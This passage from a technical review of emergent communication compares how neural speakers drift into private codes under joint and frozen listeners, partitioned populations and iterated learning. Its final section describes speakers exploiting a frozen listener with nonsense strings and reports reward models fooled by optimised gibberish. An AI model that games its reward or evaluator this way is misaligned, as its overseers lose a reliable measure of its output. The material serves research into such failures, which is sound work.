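The results change once speakers train against the fixed listener. The next table compares this listener's success with people's in the two conditions. The listener has the same weights in both.

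| Speaker | Joint training: fixed listener | Joint training: people | Fixed training: fixed listener | Fixed training: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multi-task learning | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

On average, training against the fixed listener rather than a joint one raised success with the fixed listener by 7.3 points but success with people by only 2.3, so less than a third of the improvement carried over to people. If the fixed listener's scores come from all 1,000 difficult pairs, sampling error is unlikely to explain the five-point difference.

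This suggests that the speakers exploited the fixed listener. It can't have adapted to them, so they must have learned to send messages that suit it better than they suit people. The clearest case is multi-task learning, whose success with the fixed listener rose from 0.71 to 0.80 while its success with people did not improve. The product-of-experts reranker seems to have learned some things that help people and some that help only the fixed listener, since it gained 12 points with the fixed listener and 5 with people.

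Inattentive annotators probably don't explain the gap, because people read human-written captions better than the fixed listener did. They scored 0.81 against its 0.72 on random captions, and 0.87 against 0.82 on the most distinctive ones. The fixed listener beat people by a wide margin only on some of the machine speakers. It was already 8 points ahead on the fine-tuned speaker with the KL penalty before that speaker trained against it, and training didn't widen that lead. The paper prints no messages from the speakers trained against the fixed listener, so it is hard to tell which errors they exploited.

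Freezing the listener still seems to have brought the training reward closer to human understanding. The four speakers succeeded with their own joint listeners 87% of the time on average, about 10 points more often than with people. When they were trained with the fixed listener, the gap was 6.5 points. This gives some support to both explanations of private codes, with co-adaptation accounting for part of the gap and exploitation of the fixed listener for the rest.

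*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) makes a stronger case for freezing the listener. It claims that a fixed listener largely prevents semantic drift, although a speaker can still exploit statistical anomalies in the listener's behaviour. The 2020 results support the claim about exploitation better than the claim about drift, because Lazaridou and colleagues measured semantic drift only in speakers trained with a joint listener.

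A speaker can be tested on a second frozen listener trained on a separate portion of the data, as in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021). But this test can overestimate how well people understand the speaker. In *ShapeGlot* (2019), a speaker used an internal listener to choose its descriptions of shapes. An independently trained neural listener picked the right shape 92.2% of the time, while people did so 78.7% of the time. The two neural listeners had learned from different halves of the data but had similar architectures, so they may well have shared errors. The internal listener still helped people, who did 10.4 points better than with a speaker that lacked it.

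### A private code made of true captions

Most of the speakers described so far make mistakes in English, which could explain some of their failures with people. To test whether pragmatic drift can occur without such mistakes, Lazaridou and colleagues gave the product-of-experts reranker human captions of the target instead of the captioner's sentences. Every message was then fluent English written by a person, and the reward could affect only which caption the speaker chose.

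They trained this speaker with a joint listener in three versions. The reranker and the listener's language network learned from the game in all three. Both image networks stayed frozen in the first version, only the speaker's learned in the second, and both learned in the third.

| Parts that learn from the game | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Joint minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
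| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The joint listener scored 4 points below people at the start and 8 points above them at the end. This 12-point change is well outside sampling error if the scores come from the same numbers of rounds and judgements as before. The fall in human success from 0.92 to 0.88 is less certain, since with 400 judgements per version the interval for the fall would run from roughly zero to 8 points.

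Part of the joint listener's improvement may be harmless. Its image network had been trained on photographs, and tuning it on clip art probably helped it detect details that people notice anyway. But better vision alone would not make the captions less useful to people. If the fall in human success is real, the speaker must have begun to choose captions on a basis that people don't share. Half of each change appeared when only the speaker's image network was unfrozen, so the listener's extra freedom does not fully explain either change.

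In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the joint listener picked the target. The researchers suggest that the speaker and listener had given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

Such a code can be very simple. The listener needs one bit of information to choose between two pictures, and a choice among five captions can carry up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. Suppose the speaker tends to send the hat caption when the target is the darker picture and the tent caption when it is the lighter one. A listener that learns this habit can find the target even when both captions are true of both pictures.

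A single round is weak evidence, however, because a listener that guesses picks the target half the time. Stronger evidence would be how often the joint listener succeeds across all rounds in which the caption fits both pictures equally well. The paper doesn't report this, so the main evidence for pragmatic drift is the widening gap in the table.

### How human pairs form shorthand

People also form temporary agreements on private meanings, which the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called *conceptual pacts*. Lazaridou and colleagues borrow the term for "Mike has a hat". Psychologists study these pacts using repeated reference games, in which two people describe the same unfamiliar shapes to each other many times.

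*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed 83 pairs who communicated by text about twelve tangrams, abstract figures with no standard names. Each tangram was the target six times, and descriptions grew shorter with repetition. In an older experiment the paper cites, a phrase about an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand eventually became "martini".

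The pairs' final labels were partly arbitrary, as joint codes are. Different pairs started with similar descriptions but settled on different names. One pair might shorten a description of a person raising their arms like a choir singer to "choir singer", while others called the same kind of figure a ghost or an angel.

But these labels usually grew out of descriptions that the partner had already understood. About 57% of the words in the final labels had appeared in the pair's first description of the same shape. Words that a speaker had first used for only one or a few shapes were more likely to survive, which makes sense because those words identify a shape best. People also shortened a description less after their partner had chosen the wrong shape. "Mike has a hat", by contrast, doesn't abbreviate anything that once distinguished the two pictures in English.

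This difference affects outsiders. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed newcomers single exchanges from the first and last rounds of such games, played by groups of two or six. The newcomers picked the right tangram out of twelve 62% of the time, against 8.3% by chance. They tended to do a little worse on last-round exchanges, but the size of the drop was uncertain. Their accuracy depended more on which shape the message described than on how late in the game it came.

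The researchers then selected ten games with especially idiosyncratic labels. Newcomers who read a game's messages in their original order had roughly twice the odds of answering correctly as those who read them shuffled. Having taken part in the original game helped more, at about four times the odds, although the original players may also have tried harder. Human pacts therefore exclude outsiders to some extent, but outsiders can still understand much of their meaning. By contrast, the message "Mike has a hat" gives a person no comparable help in choosing between two pictures of Mike in a hat.

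Human speakers also treat their pacts as specific to a partner. Boyce and colleagues note that people return to fuller descriptions when they talk to someone new. A speaker network that has learned a code with its training listener sends the same message to everyone for as long as its weights stay fixed, and the game gives it no signal that the reader has changed.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports earlier findings that multimodal language models perform almost as well as people when listening in these games, but struggle to shorten their descriptions as people do when speaking. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* describes a training method that addresses this. It trains only the speaker, a model with 12 billion parameters. The speaker proposes four messages per turn, a listener model guesses from each,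 and training favours the shortest successful message over longer or unsuccessful ones.

Over repeated rounds with people, the trained speaker's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Rewarding success alone made messages longer over the game, and rewarding brevity alone made them less successful. Before each message, the model reads the history of the current game, which starts empty with a new partner, so its conventions can depend on what that partner has seen.

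### Later tests with human listeners

No later study appears to have repeated the human-judged comparison of joint and fixed listeners, but several have measured parts of it on other pictures and with larger models.

In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) trained agents with a growing collection of past partners and regularly trained them again on human captions. They then tested each speaker in 1,000 games with people, using photographs and nine distractors. People understood these speakers better than those from earlier methods. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model and never played the same model twice in a row, so they had little chance to learn its habits.

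The study defines pragmatic drift as the remaining shortfall relative to games between two people. This differs from the 2020 measure, which compares the training listener with people. A speaker that sees badly also falls short of a human speaker. In one of the study's failures, for example, the speaker calls a bear a dog, which is a mistake rather than a private meaning. The researchers also discarded human messages that other participants interpreted inconsistently, which probably raised the human standard. The results show better communication with people but not how much of the improvement came from preventing private codes.

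In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter speaker by REINFORCE against fixed listeners. One kind of listener estimates where a person would look after each word of a description. Some rewards favour words that bring this estimated gaze closer to the target, or only the words needed to reach it.

Before this training, people found the object that the speaker described 75.2% of the time, and its descriptions averaged 15.4 words. Training with the gaze listener raised success to as much as 80.0% and cut descriptions to as few as 4.0 words. Training with other frozen listeners, which judged only the final choice, raised success to as much as 86%, but descriptions averaged up to 24.4 words. In the 2020 experiment, people did no better with a speaker that had been fully fine-tuned against a fixed listener than with the plain captioner.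 The newer speaker is far larger and learned from different listeners on different pictures, so its improvement has several possible causes. Its experiment had no joint listener for comparison, so we can't tell whether freezing the listener was one of them.

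## Stopped gradients, slower listeners and changing partners

Comparing a frozen listener with a co-adapting one tests only the two extremes. Researchers have also studied settings in between, where the listener keeps learning, but more slowly, from fewer partners or from a fresh start. If private codes come from co-adaptation, they should weaken as the listener adapts less to the speaker. Testing this requires knowing which weights each error signal changes, because several of these settings also alter how the speaker learns.

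### Blocking the gradient through the message

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the listener's loss in one round, $m$ the speaker's message, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ the weights of the speaker and the listener. With a differentiable message and a joint listener, the two networks follow these gradients:

$$\text{speaker: }\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \text{listener: }\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi}.$$

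Stopping the gradient at the message prevents it from reaching the speaker, so the speaker has to learn from reward. The listener's gradient is unchanged.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster et al., 2016) introduced the well-known method DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning). During training, an agent sends a real number with some noise added, so the receiving agent's error can pass back through that number into the sender's weights. After training, the agents round the number to a discrete symbol. In RIAL, the paper's reward-only method, agents always send discrete symbols and no error passes between them. The receiving agent keeps learning in both methods. The agents also invent their signals, so comparing DIAL with RIAL can't reveal drift away from English.

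The translation game can, because its agents start with English. The reward-trained speaker of Lee and colleagues lost 14.8 points of English BLEU, and the gradient-trained speaker of Lu and colleagues lost 14.9 according to the table in their paper. (The paper's text instead gives a loss of 10.2 points in English and a gain of 11.32 in German.)

The losses of 14.8 and 14.9 are less alike than they look. Lee and colleagues didn't let messages run longer than the French sentence, and the 14.9 comes from a speaker without that limit. With a similar limit, the gradient-trained speaker lost only 6.0 points. Its English was still poor: a language model trained on captions gave its messages a negative log-likelihood of 5.04, compared with 2.49 before the game and 5.33 without the limit. (Higher values mean less plausible text.)

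Drift occurred with both reward and gradients while the listener kept learning, so blocking the gradient through the message is not enough to prevent it. The results are not good evidence that reward causes more drift than gradients do, because the two teams' speakers started with different English scores, 27.18 and 29.39, and trained at very different learning rates.

### Slowing the listener down

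Another way to limit the listener's adaptation is to update it less often. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* does this in a reconstruction game with two speakers and two listeners that start without a language. The game has 256 objects, each with four attributes that can take four values, and the networks train on 80% of the objects. In every round, a random speaker plays with a random listener. The speaker's weights are then updated with probability $p_S$ and the listener's with probability $p_L$.

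The speaker's gradient still comes from reward and the listener's from its own loss, and only the frequency of updates varies. The researchers tried update probabilities from 0.01 to 1, so at one extreme a speaker receives on average a hundred updates for each one its listener receives.

The faster the speakers learned relative to the listeners (a higher $p_S/p_L$), the more the two speakers agreed on their messages (rank correlation 0.96) and the more consistently each used a single message per object (0.97). The messages also became more compositional (0.63), and the pairs did somewhat better on new objects (0.34). Speeding up or slowing down both sides together had no clear effect on any of these measures, so the total amount of training doesn't explain the result.

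The two extremes suggest why. A very fast listener has almost perfectly learned the speaker's current code by the time the speaker changes again, so any unambiguous code earns full reward. A very slow listener is nearly frozen while the speaker learns, so only a few messages earn the highest reward for each object. Because both speakers learn with the same listeners, they tend to settle on the same messages. The researchers also suggest that slow listeners favour codes that are easy to learn.

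This fits the co-adaptation explanation, but it doesn't measure private codes, because no outside listener took part. It also can't test the critical learning speed in the two-word model, which concerns whether a pair keeps meanings it already has.

Learning speed can also change unintentionally when networks differ in size. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers froze a listener that had already trained with one speaker and paired it with new speakers of different sizes. Larger speakers learned faster, with those of 512, 128 and 32 hidden units needing about 100, 250 and 900 batches of examples to reach 95% accuracy on the training objects. All eventually reached the same accuracy, although training became unstable for the smallest. A speaker can thus learn to use a frozen listener's invented code from reward alone, though the study doesn't report whether the new speakers'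 messages matched those of the listener's earlier partner.

The number of agents matters for the same reason. If one speaker plays with a hundred listeners, the speaker takes part in every round and each listener in only one out of a hundred. When the researchers varied the numbers of speakers and listeners, the codes changed much as they had with unequal learning speeds. An experiment that changes the ratio of speakers to listeners therefore also changes how fast each side learns, unless it corrects for this.

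### Listeners that learn from one speaker only

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how partners in games with shared interests overfit to each other's quirks and explore too little. Larger populations often do little to fix this, even though a speaker with many listeners can't rely on the habits of one. In the learning-speed study, bigger groups of identically trained agents did no better than small ones on any measure. When agents learned at different speeds, going from two speakers and two listeners to twenty of each raised compositionality by 22% on average, but the big groups still didn't surpass the best small group with a well-chosen speed ratio.

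Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, trace this to the listeners. In an ordinary population, speaker $i$ earns reward from every listener it plays with, and each listener learns from every speaker it hears. If one speaker calls a dog "ba" and another calls it "du", a shared listener learns both words. The speakers then have no reason to agree on one, as long as neither uses the other's word for something else.

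The mathematics extends the ideal listener from the single-pair game. If all speakers play with all listeners, a listener with enough capacity learns the best reading of the speakers' combined messages. Write $\bar\pi(m \mid x)$ for the average probability that a speaker in the population sends $m$ for object $x$. The best reading is then

$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\bar\pi(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\bar\pi(m \mid x')}.$$

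All the listeners converge to this reading, and the speakers' total objective becomes the reward that a single speaker using $\bar\pi$ would earn with that reading. The formula has the same form for two agents as for two hundred. A larger population may still make learning harder, but it doesn't add a new incentive.

Michel and colleagues instead *partition* the population. They assign each speaker $i$ its own listener $i$, and that listener's weights change only in response to that speaker's messages. Speakers still play with other listeners and still learn from the rewards, but those listeners don't learn from them. Leaving out constant weights, the population then maximises

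$$\sum_i \Big( \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,m \sim \pi_i}\big[R(x, \rho_i^*)\big]}_{\text{internal communication}} + \sum_{j \neq i} \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,m \sim \pi_i}\big[R(x, \rho_j^*)\big]}_{\text{mutual intelligibility}} \Big),$$

where $\rho_j^*$ is the ideal reading of speaker $j$'s messages, and the inner sum covers the listeners that speaker $i$ plays with. A listener that has learned only "du" for dogs now misreads "ba", and the speaker that sent "ba" loses reward. Since the listener won't learn the word, the speaker has to change its own.

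In their main test, Michel and colleagues arranged 20 speaker–listener pairs in a ring and trained each speaker with its own listener and those of its two neighbours. They then measured how well speakers communicated with listeners elsewhere in the ring.

| Objects | Population | Accuracy with training partners | Accuracy with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 97.1% | 5.4% |
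| Photographs | Partitioned | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Attribute lists | Ordinary | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Attribute lists | Partitioned | 99.8% | 40.4% |

For photographs, this is close to the difference between a private code and a shared one, although the agents performed almost equally well with their training partners. The result was weaker for attribute lists, and accuracy varied widely between pairs (mean 40.4%, standard deviation 29 points).

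The way accuracy changed during training also supports co-adaptation as the cause. In the ordinary population, accuracy with photographs rose for all pairs of agents during roughly the first ten passes through the data. After that, agents kept improving with their training partners but got worse with everyone else. In the partitioned population, accuracy between distant agents rose quickly once neighbours understood each other almost perfectly, and it was still rising slowly after 150 passes.

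Gupta and colleagues had suspected a different failure in populations whose members stay the same, in which the agents gradually lose their initial differences until they all share the same ad hoc conventions. The agents in the ordinary ring didn't become that alike. Neighbouring speakers' messages for the same photograph had an average similarity of only 0.28, where 1 means identical, yet their listeners understood them 97% of the time. But the worry could still apply to a partitioned population, because its "new partners" belong to the same ring as the speaker and are linked to the speaker through a chain of neighbours. Nothing would lead agents in a separately trained ring to invent the same words.

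Michel and colleagues also varied the amount of co-adaptation. In a population of ten pairs, each listener learned from the messages of speakers outside its pair with probability $\alpha$, from 0 (fully partitioned) to 1 (ordinary). Every version reached more than 99% accuracy. Compositionality was highest at $\alpha = 0$, fell as soon as $\alpha$ reached 0.1, and kept falling as $\alpha$ rose to 1. In a separate test, they made speakers play less often with other pairs' listeners. Compositionality stayed high until such games almost disappeared. So the benefit comes from speakers regularly playing with listeners that don't adapt to them, and even a few such games provide much of it.

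This experiment controls for learning speed better than most. Whenever speaker $i$ plays, the researchers update its own listener on its messages, even if another listener provides the reward. Each listener therefore receives about as many updates as in an ordinary population. A naive version of partitioning would update a listener only when it played with its own speaker, which is rare in a large population. Each listener still has an easier task, because it has only one code to learn.

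Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024), in *NeLLCom-X*, describe partitioning as freezing a listener while it communicates with other speakers. They consider it less realistic as a model of people, who refine their understanding in every conversation. That objection matters for simulating how languages evolve, but freezing the listener is useful for finding the cause of private codes because it separates the speaker's adaptation from the listener's.

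### Resetting the listener

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), Li and Bowling periodically replace the listener. A speaker and a listener train together for a set period. The researchers then reset the listener to new random weights, keep the speaker's weights, and continue training, repeating the cycle many times. They don't block any gradients. Between resets, the listener learns from its loss and the speaker from its reward, as in an ordinary joint game.

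When a code is hard to learn, the speaker's reward stays low until each new listener has learned it. New listeners learn a regular code sooner. The early-stopping listener in Rita and colleagues' study of overfitting extends this idea by starting again after every speaker update.

Besides changing the pair's shared history, a reset removes everything the listener had memorised, makes it a poor listener for a while, and returns it to the phase when it learns fastest. If the listener began with English, a reset to random weights erases that too, and the new listener can then learn English only from a speaker that may already have drifted. Resets can therefore make a code easier for newcomers to learn without bringing it any closer to a human language.

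### Copying the speaker before it drifts too far

Lu and colleagues adapted the idea of successive generations to agents that already know a language. Their method, *seeded iterated learning*, starts with a speaker and listener that have learned from human examples. They call this pair the students and repeat the following steps:

1. Copy both students to make a teacher speaker and a teacher listener.
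2. Train the teachers together on the game for 4,000 steps. Both teachers' weights change, and the listener's gradient passes through the message to the speaker.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for the training sentences, and train the student speaker to imitate them for 200 steps. The student speaker receives no reward and no gradient from any listener.
4. Hold the student speaker fixed and train the student listener on its messages for 300 steps.
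5. Discard the teachers and begin again with the updated students.

The teachers can co-adapt freely during their 4,000 steps, but only what the student speaker learns in 200 steps of imitation carries over. Lu and colleagues expect brief imitation to pass on regular habits more readily than odd ones. In most rounds, the student's messages were more plausible English than its teacher's.

The method is called "seeded" because the students keep their weights from one round to the next. Lu and colleagues cite earlier mathematical work which found that iterated learning by ideal learners eventually erases the starting language, so new, randomly initialized students would be a poor way to preserve English. When the researchers instead periodically reset the students to the original pretrained model, the German translations soon stopped improving.

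The table gives results from the translation game, averaged over five runs. The last column shows how often a separate model, given the English message, picked the right picture out of 20 (chance is 5%).

| Training during the game | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| Listener only | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| Both, ordinary joint training | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
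| Both, with limited message length | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Both, with continued training on human examples | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning kept the original English score and produced the best German. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and switched to ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while German kept improving. Evidently, the repeated copying had held back the drift only while it continued.

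Continued training on human examples adds a second gradient, from human text, and leaves the agents free to adapt to each other. With the two losses weighted equally, it did almost as well as seeded iterated learning, scoring slightly higher on English and on finding pictures and about one point lower on German. Giving the human examples five times as much weight raised the English score to 30.84 but lowered the German score to 24.64. Seeded iterated learning avoided this trade-off and needed no human examples after the start.

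Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare translations. When they could see the French original, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from ordinary joint training in 88% of comparisons. They preferred them to the untrained speaker's translations in 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants judged translation quality, so the results don't measure how well a person could act as the listener.

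### Why three agents can succeed where two fail

Some studies change only how many partners each agent has. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, agents take turns speaking and listening. The speaker sees one of two states and sends a signal, and the listener chooses one of two actions. Each state has one correct action, but the agents don't know which, and the speaker never sees what the listener does. Each agent keeps a running total of the reward that every signal has brought it, with separate records for speaking and listening, and uses no neural network.

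After 10,000 rounds, pairs always earned the full reward. Yet in 51% of rounds, the listener took an action that the speaker would not have taken in response to the same signal. In about 40% of the 1,000 runs, the agents always agreed on which action each signal meant, and in another 40% they never did.

The reason can be worked out by hand. Let $s_i = 1$ if agent $i$ sends "ba" for the first state and "du" for the second, and $s_i = -1$ if it does the reverse. Let $l_i = 1$ if it responds to "ba" with the action that is correct in the first state, and $l_i = -1$ if it responds with the other one. Agent $i$ can speak successfully to agent $j$ whenever $s_i = l_j$. For two agents, this requires only

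$$s_1 = l_2 \quad\text{and}\quad s_2 = l_1.$$

Nothing requires $s_1 = l_1$, so an agent can send "ba" for the first state and respond to it as if it meant the second. Its partner does the opposite, and they always succeed. If all three members of a group talk to one another, the conditions include

$$s_1 = l_2 = s_3 = l_1,$$

so each agent has to use signals the way it reads them. This also fits the foraging game, where agents trained in pairs couldn't understand copies of themselves and a third agent largely solved the problem.

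The simulation results are consistent with this. In groups of three without restrictions, misunderstandings fell to 2% of rounds. When two of the three agents couldn't talk to each other, misunderstandings stayed at 50%, because the condition linking those two was missing. Four agents split into two groups and allowed to talk only across groups did no better. Adding agents helps only if at least three of them all talk to one another.

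The hidden disagreement mattered when partners changed. After a newcomer joined a trained pair, the average reward was only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. When a newcomer joined an unrestricted group of three, the reward returned to 0.99. The learning rule may explain part of the pairs' lower reward. The original agents had stopped exploring after 5,000 rounds and had accumulated large reward totals for their old habits, so they may have been almost frozen by the time the newcomer arrived.

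In NeLLCom-X, agents learn an artificial language with 18 content words and an optional object marker before they play. Each agent both speaks and listens, and regularly plays with itself and with others. Lian and colleagues found this self-play necessary for agents to keep understanding themselves as their language changed. Pairs that had learned different languages quickly moved towards one they both understood, and larger groups ended up with less redundant languages.

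Agents that played only with themselves also drifted from the language they had learned. They gradually dropped the object markers, and did so faster when a fixed word order already showed which noun was the object. Another reader of that language could probably still understand the result. Each agent's speaking and listening networks share the weights that represent words and meanings, so updating one also changes the other. Freezing only the listener would require separating the two networks first.

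### Which comparisons isolate the listener's learning

The table compares what each intervention changes.

| Intervention | What changes the speaker's weights | What changes the listener's weights | What else differs from ordinary joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient blocked at the message | Reward | Its loss on the speaker's messages | The speaker's signal is noisier and less detailed |
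| Slower listener | Reward | The same loss, less often | The listener is less skilled at each stage |
| Partitioned population | Reward from several listeners | Its loss on one speaker's messages | Each listener has fewer codes to learn |
| Listener resets | Reward or gradient | The same loss, from new random weights | The listener loses its skill and any English it knew |
| Seeded iterated learning | Imitation of a jointly trained teacher | Its loss on a fixed speaker's messages | The speaker's objective and the length of joint training |
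| Larger group | Reward from several listeners | Its loss on several speakers' messages | Possibly each side's learning speed |

The listener still learns when the gradient is blocked, so blocking it tests the speaker's learning signal rather than the listener's adaptation. The slower listener and the partitioned population come closest to isolating that adaptation. Of the two, only the partitioned population was tested with new partners, and the improvement from 5.4% to 96.2% is the strongest evidence here that a listener's adaptation to its speakers can make a code private.

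That evidence comes from invented codes. The translation game starts from English instead, and the successful remedies there all changed how the speaker learned. A more direct test would train the translation speaker by reward as usual and vary only how often the listener updates, including a condition where it never updates.

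## How a speaker exploits an overconfident frozen listener

A listener that never updates can't learn its speaker's habits, but a speaker trained with it can still end up with a private code. The listener may already respond to some meaningless strings as if they named the target, and the speaker only has to find them.

### A nonsense string that beats the right phrase

Suppose the target is a red circle and the distractors are a blue circle and a red square. A frozen listener that learned from English captions might respond to four messages like this (the numbers are invented):

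| Message | Listener's probability for the target | Speaker's loss | What a person would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red circle" | 0.90 | 0.11 | Pick the target |
| "red" | 0.48 | 0.73 | Guess between the two red shapes |
| "lum tak" | 0.02 | 3.91 | Guess |
| "vex vex oro" | 0.99 | 0.01 | Guess |

The speaker's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the target. Training favours "vex vex oro" over "red circle" because the listener assigns the target a higher probability when it receives "vex vex oro". English affects the loss only through the listener, which is overconfident about this string, so the loss doesn't penalise the speaker for departing from English.

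Most nonsense strings may fail, as "lum tak" does, but the speaker needs only one that beats the right phrase, and a larger vocabulary offers far more candidates. With messages of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), a vocabulary of 15 allows about 6 × 10¹¹ strings, while the language model GPT-2's vocabulary of about 51,000 allows about 10⁴⁷.

The speaker's incentive to use nonsense also depends on the form of the reward. If the listener always picks the picture it rates most probable and the speaker earns 1 for a hit, "red circle" and "vex vex oro" both earn 1 every time. A speaker that already uses "red circle" gains nothing by switching, but one that starts without any English could still settle on nonsense because it tries a working nonsense string first.

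Strings like "vex vex oro" are *adversarial examples*, inputs optimised until a network misjudges them. The speaker's training does the same kind of search, although nobody intends an attack. Recent models have the same weakness. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models, which score answers in place of human judges, can rate optimised gibberish above good answers even though they give random strings low scores.

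A frozen listener never corrects such an error, so a string that misleads it once will mislead it whenever the same pictures come up. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The model in training kept apologising until the training collapsed. The paper proposes using a reward model that adapts to the model it scores.

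Adaptation alone would not help in a language game, though. A joint listener would receive "vex vex oro" labelled with the red circle, and become even more confident that the string means that picture. To correct the error, the listener has to learn from someone outside the game, such as a person who reads the string and can't tell which picture it means.

### Fifteen tokens or 51,000

In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White, Mu and Goodman produced this failure by enlarging the vocabulary. Their games use ShapeWorld, an artificial dataset of pictures that each show one coloured shape, with program-generated captions such as "blue circle". The speaker has to distinguish a target picture from two distractors.

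The researchers first trained the listeners on these captions until each picked the right picture at least 92% of the time, then froze them. They trained the speakers with Gumbel-Softmax, which let the frozen listener's gradient reach the speaker through the message. The speaker's loss never compared its messages with captions, and the paper describes no earlier training on captions, so the listener was the speaker's only source of English. Because the speakers started with no English to lose, the experiment tests whether they can acquire it from a listener, although Wang and colleagues call the result semantic drift.

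In one condition, both agents used only the 15 tokens of the ShapeWorld captions. In the other, they had GPT-2's full vocabulary, but the listener still learned only from ShapeWorld captions. The table gives averages over ten runs. Random guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

| Measure | 15 tokens | 51,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success with training listener, training games | 99% | 98% |
| Success with training listener, new games | 90% | 94% |
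| Success with held-out listener, training games | 80% | 37% |
| Success with held-out listener, new games | 80% | 36% |
| Tokens that belong to the ShapeWorld captions | 100% | 1% |

The large-vocabulary speaker did almost as well on new games as on its training games, so it had not simply memorised them. It had learned a code that covered new combinations of pictures but worked with only one listener. Ranking the speakers by their success with the training listener on new games would have put this speaker above the small-vocabulary one, even though held-out listeners understood the small-vocabulary speaker far better.

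The small-vocabulary speaker's 100% in the last row was guaranteed because it had no other tokens to use. It still lost 10 points on new games when the listener changed, although every listener understood ordinary captions at least 92% of the time. A small vocabulary therefore seems to limit exploitation without ending it, because the speaker can still combine familiar words in odd ways, such as "red green shape".

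### Why the listener was so sure

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to poor *calibration*. A well-calibrated listener is right about as often as its probabilities imply, so it should be unsure about a string it can't interpret. They measured a listener's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for the three pictures:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i.$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy of the listener's guess is 0 when it assigns all the probability to one picture and about 1.10 when it assigns equal probability to all three. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 give an entropy of about 0.06.

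An ideal listener would have entropy near 0 for ShapeWorld captions and near the maximum for strings with no ShapeWorld tokens. The single listener had very low entropy for both.

This is possible because the listener's probabilities depend only on how the pictures' scores compare. If one picture scores 5.3 points higher than the other two, its probability is 0.99 whether the message is a familiar caption or gibberish, because nothing in the calculation represents unfamiliarity. The 92% accuracy is no protection either, because the researchers measured it on captions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly says that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee reliability on the unusual outputs that optimisation will select for.

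However, the unfamiliar strings in the entropy test came from a speaker trained to make a single listener confident. The test therefore shows that the listener is overconfident about strings found by a search, which is what matters for exploitation. It doesn't show that the listener is overconfident about nonsense in general, which random strings would have tested.

### Thirty listeners instead of one

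The researchers' remedy was to train the speaker on the average probability from an *ensemble* of $n$ frozen listeners:

$$\bar q(t \mid m) = \frac{q_1(t \mid m) + \dots + q_n(t \mid m)}{n},$$

where $q_j(t \mid m)$ is the probability that listener $j$ gives to target $t$ after message $m$. Each listener started from different random weights and learned from a different portion of the data.

Training on captions that use "red circle" correctly pushes all the listeners towards the same reading of it, but doesn't align their readings of strings that never occur in captions. Their internal representations of unused tokens probably stay close to their random starting values, which differ between listeners. A string that makes one listener confident in a picture may therefore lead another to choose a different one.

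Averaging over listeners can help a lot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each listener, given nonsense, puts a probability of 0.99 on one picture chosen at random. With a single listener, a third of all nonsense strings would beat a correct phrase that gets 0.90. With 30 independent listeners, a string beats the phrase only if at least 28 of them put 0.99 on the target, which is true of about one string in a hundred billion. But that would still leave about 10³⁶ such strings among GPT-2's 10⁴⁷, and the speaker can find them by following the gradient of all 30 listeners at once. Real listeners also share some errors, which makes the speaker's search easier.

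In the experiment, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed as the ensemble grew from 1 to 10, 20 and 30 listeners, and speakers still succeeded in new games. With 30 listeners, 48.4% of the speaker's tokens appeared in the ShapeWorld captions, up from 1.0%. The ensemble was less certain than the single listener about unfamiliar strings, but this comparison favours the ensemble because the strings came from a speaker trained with a single listener.

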